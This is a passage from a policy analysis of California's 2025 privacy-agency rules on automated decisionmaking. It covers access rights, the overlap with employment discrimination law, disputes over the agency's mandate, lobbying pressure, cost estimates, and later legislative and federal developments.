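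A worker who remembers the notice and makes an access request should still learn something useful. The coalition called the access right "a hollow promise" because the employer no longer has to share "the actual output", and it was right about the output. When business commenters objected to disclosing a person's specific output and the parameters behind it, the California Privacy Protection Agency described such details as guidance on what a business may provide. Its reply to the coalition did not claim that a business must hand over the output.

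"Hollow promise" goes too far, however. The chain must explain the software's logic and how it used the output to dismiss her. If it says that recorded absences led to her dismissal, she can compare this with the shifts she worked. She may also be able to get the records themselves. Business commenters argued that the CCPA's general right of access already covers personal information that ADMT uses or produces. A reply to an ADMT request must also explain how to use her other CCPA rights. She would then need to make two requests, and she would have to work out for herself that she should make the first.

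### What employment discrimination law adds

The agency argues that other laws already prohibit discrimination. For employment, the best test of that argument is a set of California Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main employment discrimination law, to automated systems. The act's ban on job discrimination generally applies to employers with five or more employees.

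The council's regulations cover more kinds of software than the privacy rules do. They apply to a system that makes an employment decision or helps a human make one, so an employer can't avoid them by having a manager review each score. Their examples include software that screens résumés, analyzes faces or voices in online interviews, or directs job ads to particular groups. An employer can also break the law without intending to discriminate if its software disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer can't justify using it.

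These regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but they give them a reason to. If a worker sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested its system, how good the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep data from their automated systems for four years, so a lawyer for the fired fast-food worker could ask for records showing whether the scanner failed more often for people of the worker's race.

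She would first have to suspect the scanner, and the council's regulations do not require the employer to tell her about it. The regulations also would not help if the scanner worked badly for everyone, since an inaccurate system is not necessarily discriminatory. Business commenters had cited possible overlap with the council's rules as a reason for the California Privacy Protection Agency to read its mandate narrowly. The two sets of rules overlap less than that argument suggests, because the privacy rules could have required the notice and testing that the council's regulations leave out.

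The Fair Employment and Housing Act protects independent contractors from harassment but generally not from other job discrimination. If a faulty face scan locks a gig courier out of work, the courier may therefore depend more than an employee would on the privacy rules, which no longer require anyone to check the scan.

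## Whether the agency kept to its mandate

Critics said the agency gave in to lobbying and did less than the voters had required. Many business groups said Proposition 24 did not allow rules as broad as the November 2024 draft. Both could be wrong about the law, since the voters may have left the agency free to adopt either the draft or the final rules.

### What Proposition 24 allows and requires

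The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) made the fullest legal case for narrowing the rules in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), comments it sent the agency that February. CalChamber argued that the statute's phrase "automated decisionmaking" covers only technology that is automated and itself makes the decision. On this reading, a decision isn't automated if a person can overturn it, and software that only informs a person doesn't make a decision. CalChamber also thought that duties such as testing for discrimination had nothing to do with privacy.

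The argument about overturning decisions would exempt almost every business decision, because somebody can nearly always overturn one. A lender whose software refused applicants overnight could escape the rules by giving one manager the power to reverse a refusal. The agency did not accept that the statute covers only "solely" automated decisions.

CalChamber went further and denied that the statute creates a separate right to opt out of ADMT. On its reading, the agency could only explain how the CCPA's existing opt-outs, which cover the sale and sharing of data and the use of sensitive data, apply when a business uses ADMT. Those opt-outs would seem to apply whatever technology a business uses, so the provision on ADMT would add very little. The agency's board chair, Jennifer Urban, said at the July 2025 meeting that the opt-out right is "in the statute that we must implement", according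 to a transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025).

The labor coalition drew the opposite conclusion from the statute's reference to profiling. The CCPA defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts things such as a person's health, economic situation or performance at work. So a program that forecasts which warehouse workers will fall behind seems to be profiling, even if a manager decides what to do about them. The final rules leave out profiling of that kind. The California Privacy Protection Agency made this limit explicit after business commenters complained that the definition might otherwise cover all profiling.

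This is good evidence that voters intended the rules to cover more than the final definition does, but weaker evidence that the agency broke the law, because the statute doesn't specify which uses of profiling require an opt-out and an agency can reasonably start with the riskiest uses.

EPIC raised a stronger legal objection about risk assessments. The statute requires the agency to make businesses submit a risk assessment "on a regular basis" and to publish a report summarizing the assessments it receives. EPIC argued that the summary information businesses now send does not meet this requirement. The agency can demand a fuller report, but a document sent only on request is hard to describe as a regular submission.

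EPIC also joined the American Civil Liberties Union's California affiliate in arguing that the agency may regulate topics the statute doesn't list, because the list begins with "including, but not limited to". That argument supports the agency's power to adopt the November 2024 draft, but doesn't show that the agency had to adopt it. As CalChamber pointed out, Proposition 24 also required the agency to protect privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", so the agency could legitimately consider cost.

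The measure's language on matching other states offers weaker support for the business groups' position. It favors compatibility with other privacy laws to the extent that this "advances consumer privacy and business compliance". Copying a weaker law makes compliance easier but does not obviously advance privacy. EPIC added that states should learn from their own experience, and that companies operating in several states would probably follow California's standard if it were the strictest.

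### Whether to leave AI to the Legislature

CalChamber objected that five unelected board members were adopting policies that elected representatives had rejected. In 2024 the Legislature considered AB 2930, which would have required impact assessments for important automated decisions. Legislators removed a role for the agency from the bill before it failed.

However, voters had already directed the agency to write rules on ADMT when they passed Proposition 24, and a later bill's failure did not cancel that instruction. In April 2025, nearly 30 unions and advocacy groups made a more political reply in an open letter, which EPIC posted as *CCPA Open Letter* (2025). They wrote that many of the groups asking the agency to defer to the Legislature were also opposing bills on automated decisions there. This suggests that deferring would have left California without such rules for some time, though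 it doesn't settle who should make them.

### The pressure on the agency

Business groups and their representatives supplied 90% of the comments on the draft rules before the agency's 2024 listening sessions, according to its former executive director, Ashkan Soltani, in LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a republished CalMatters article. Soltani later left the agency, as did Vinhcent Le, the board member who had led the drafting of the ADMT rules. The open letter says Le was "unceremoniously removed" in January 2025.

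Eighteen legislators told the agency on 19 February that it had no authority over AI and should "redraft all" of its regulations. Their letter, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), was on the California Legislature's letterhead, but CalChamber had drafted it. The lead signer, Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, confirmed this to Bloomberg (*California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The legislators may have agreed with every word, but the letter is poor evidence that they reached their view independently of CalChamber.

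Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April, according to Fisher Phillips' *Battle Over California's Proposed AI Rules*. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* reports that he warned of "significant unintended consequences" and "substantial costs", and said the agency could meet its obligations "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate".

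The retreat began before his letter. On 4 April the board had already discussed three narrower definitions of ADMT, one of them limited to technology that "substantially replaces human decision making", according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). The governor may still have influenced the board, because he wrote that his office had been raising its concerns with agency staff "over the last year".

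Some of the opposition came from inside the agency. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped write Proposition 24, argued that the draft went beyond the agency's authority, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025). He also worried that companies would overwhelm the agency's small staff with lawsuits, or persuade Congress to override California's privacy law with a weaker one. His reading of the measure deserves some weight, but voters approved its text rather than what he meant by it. His fear of lawsuits is a practical reason for caution that would apply even to a lawful rule.

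The record therefore supports the claim that pressure contributed to the cuts. It can't show how much the board would have cut without it.

### How the board explained its choice

At the May 2025 meeting, staff told the board that it could restore the wider coverage of profiling and ADMT training, and called this "ultimately a policy decision" (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Board Meeting* transcript, 2025). The agency was therefore narrowing the rules by choice, not because it believed the law required it to. Staff described the approach as iterative, meaning the board could begin with fewer uses and add others later.

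Board members were uneasy about parts of the revised rules but approved them unanimously. Brandie Nonnecke worried that if businesses defined what a risk assessment looked like, they would be "writing the exam by which they're graded". Mactaggart thought the rules were in better shape than before, while Urban said the board had "cut to the bone", according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. Another member, Drew Liebert, said "we are absolutely in a data risk emergency". Consumer Watchdog found it odd that members who gave such warnings had voted for weaker protections.

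In July the agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, told the board that the rules struck an appropriate balance and stayed within the agency's authority. Mactaggart reminded the meeting that "nothing is written in stone," as IAPP reported.

Some business groups were relieved, while others remained opposed. In May, Edwin Lombard, a lobbyist for the California African-American Chamber of Commerce, called the changes a "step in the right direction", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). At the July meeting, Julian Canete of the California Hispanic Chamber of Commerce praised the new ADMT definitions and the removal of references to AI, and said that small businesses needed "every possible form of economic relief".

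The Entertainment Software Association welcomed "significant improvements" in its *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* (2025) but asked for further changes to the risk assessment and cybersecurity rules. Robert Boykin of the industry group TechNet said at the July meeting that the agency should concentrate on privacy instead of "broadly attempting to regulate" automated technology and AI. After the vote, CalChamber complained that the board had seemingly ignored about 400 pages of comments.

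The agency generally moved toward business as it revised the rules, although it refused many of the further cuts that businesses wanted. Complaints from both sides therefore don't prove that it found a fair middle. On the central question of scope, CalChamber got most of what it had requested in February, which was an opt-out only where ADMT makes a significant decision without human involvement. It lost on other points. For example, it had wanted to remove every duty to disclose ADMT before a person asks, but the agency kept the Pre-use Notice. The coalition was right about the general direction when it said that each draft "conceded more and more" to business. It also said that the agency had adopted none of the recommendations in the coalition's letter of 9 January 2025.

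### What the cost estimates measure

The agency's staff produced several estimates, which cover different things.

| Estimate | Before the May 2025 changes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| First-year cost, apparently of the ADMT rules alone | $834 million | $143 million |
| First-year cost of the whole package | $3.5 billion | About 64% less |
| Ten-year direct cost of the whole package | Over $10 billion | $4.8 billion |
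| Share of CCPA firms under the ADMT rules | Scenarios of 25%, 50% and 100% | At most about 10% |
| Ten-year benefits of the whole package | $192 billion | $282 billion |

LAist's article reports a drop from $834 million to $143 million but doesn't say which rules it covers. These figures can't cover the whole package, which includes cybersecurity audits and had a first-year estimate of $3.5 billion. The 64% reduction for the package comes partly from giving businesses longer to complete their first audits. Staff called their May figures preliminary and said they had not had time for a deeper analysis.

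The article also reports that 90% of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to comply. That is true only if the earlier ADMT rules would have applied to every firm under the CCPA. If they would have applied to a quarter of those firms, reducing coverage to 10% of CCPA firms would release 60% of the businesses originally covered. That would still be a large cut, but the agency did not know how many firms the earlier rules would have covered.

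The coalition made a different mistake with the 10% figure. It reasoned that fewer than 10% of workers would have protection, because a firm might not use ADMT on its whole workforce. But if the firms that use ADMT are mostly large employers, they could employ far more than 10% of workers, so the share with protection could be above or below 10%.

None of the cost figures measures what people lose when software wrongly rejects them for a job or an apartment. The benefit figures don't measure these losses either, because they come largely from the drop in crime expected from the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Kemp said the benefit estimate rose to $282 billion partly because a mathematical error had made the original estimate too low, so the increase doesn't show that narrower rules do more good.

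EPIC responded to the complaint about costs by pointing out that the agency had already found the November 2024 proposal worthwhile. The agency had estimated that a risk assessment would cost a firm $6,768 in the first year, and companies that comply with European or Colorado privacy law would already have done some of the work. EPIC added that the agency could not put a price on many benefits to consumers, including greater control over their data.

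This is a good answer to the claim that the earlier package would have cost more than it was worth, but a weaker defense of its ADMT rules. If most of the measured benefit comes from preventing cybercrime, the agency could drop many of the ADMT provisions and keep most of it. A proper comparison would need an estimate of how many bad decisions the wider rules would have prevented, and neither side offered one.

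The legislators cited the economic model's estimate of 98,000 initial job losses, while Kemp cited its estimate of more than 300,000 additional jobs by 2037. These estimates don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different versions of the rules. CalChamber cited the predicted losses in arguing against the rules, but it also called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin".

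### After the vote

Labor groups also sought protection from the Legislature, which passed Senate Bill 7, the "No Robo Bosses" bill, in September 2025. The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and required a notice when they relied mainly on software for such a decision, much like the notice the agency had deleted from its own rules.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October. He objected to its broad notice requirements and wanted to assess the agency's new rules before approving more legislation. He had earlier pressed the agency to narrow those same rules. Their ADMT duties don't begin until 2027, so workers will have a long wait.

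The federal government also threatened the rules. In May 2025 a House committee proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws on AI and automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency opposed it in a letter, described in its *CPPA Opposes Enforcement Moratorium in House Energy & Commerce Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Deleting the words "artificial intelligence" from the rules would not have protected them, because the proposal also covered automated decisionmaking. Congress dropped the moratorium, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself cancel California's rules.
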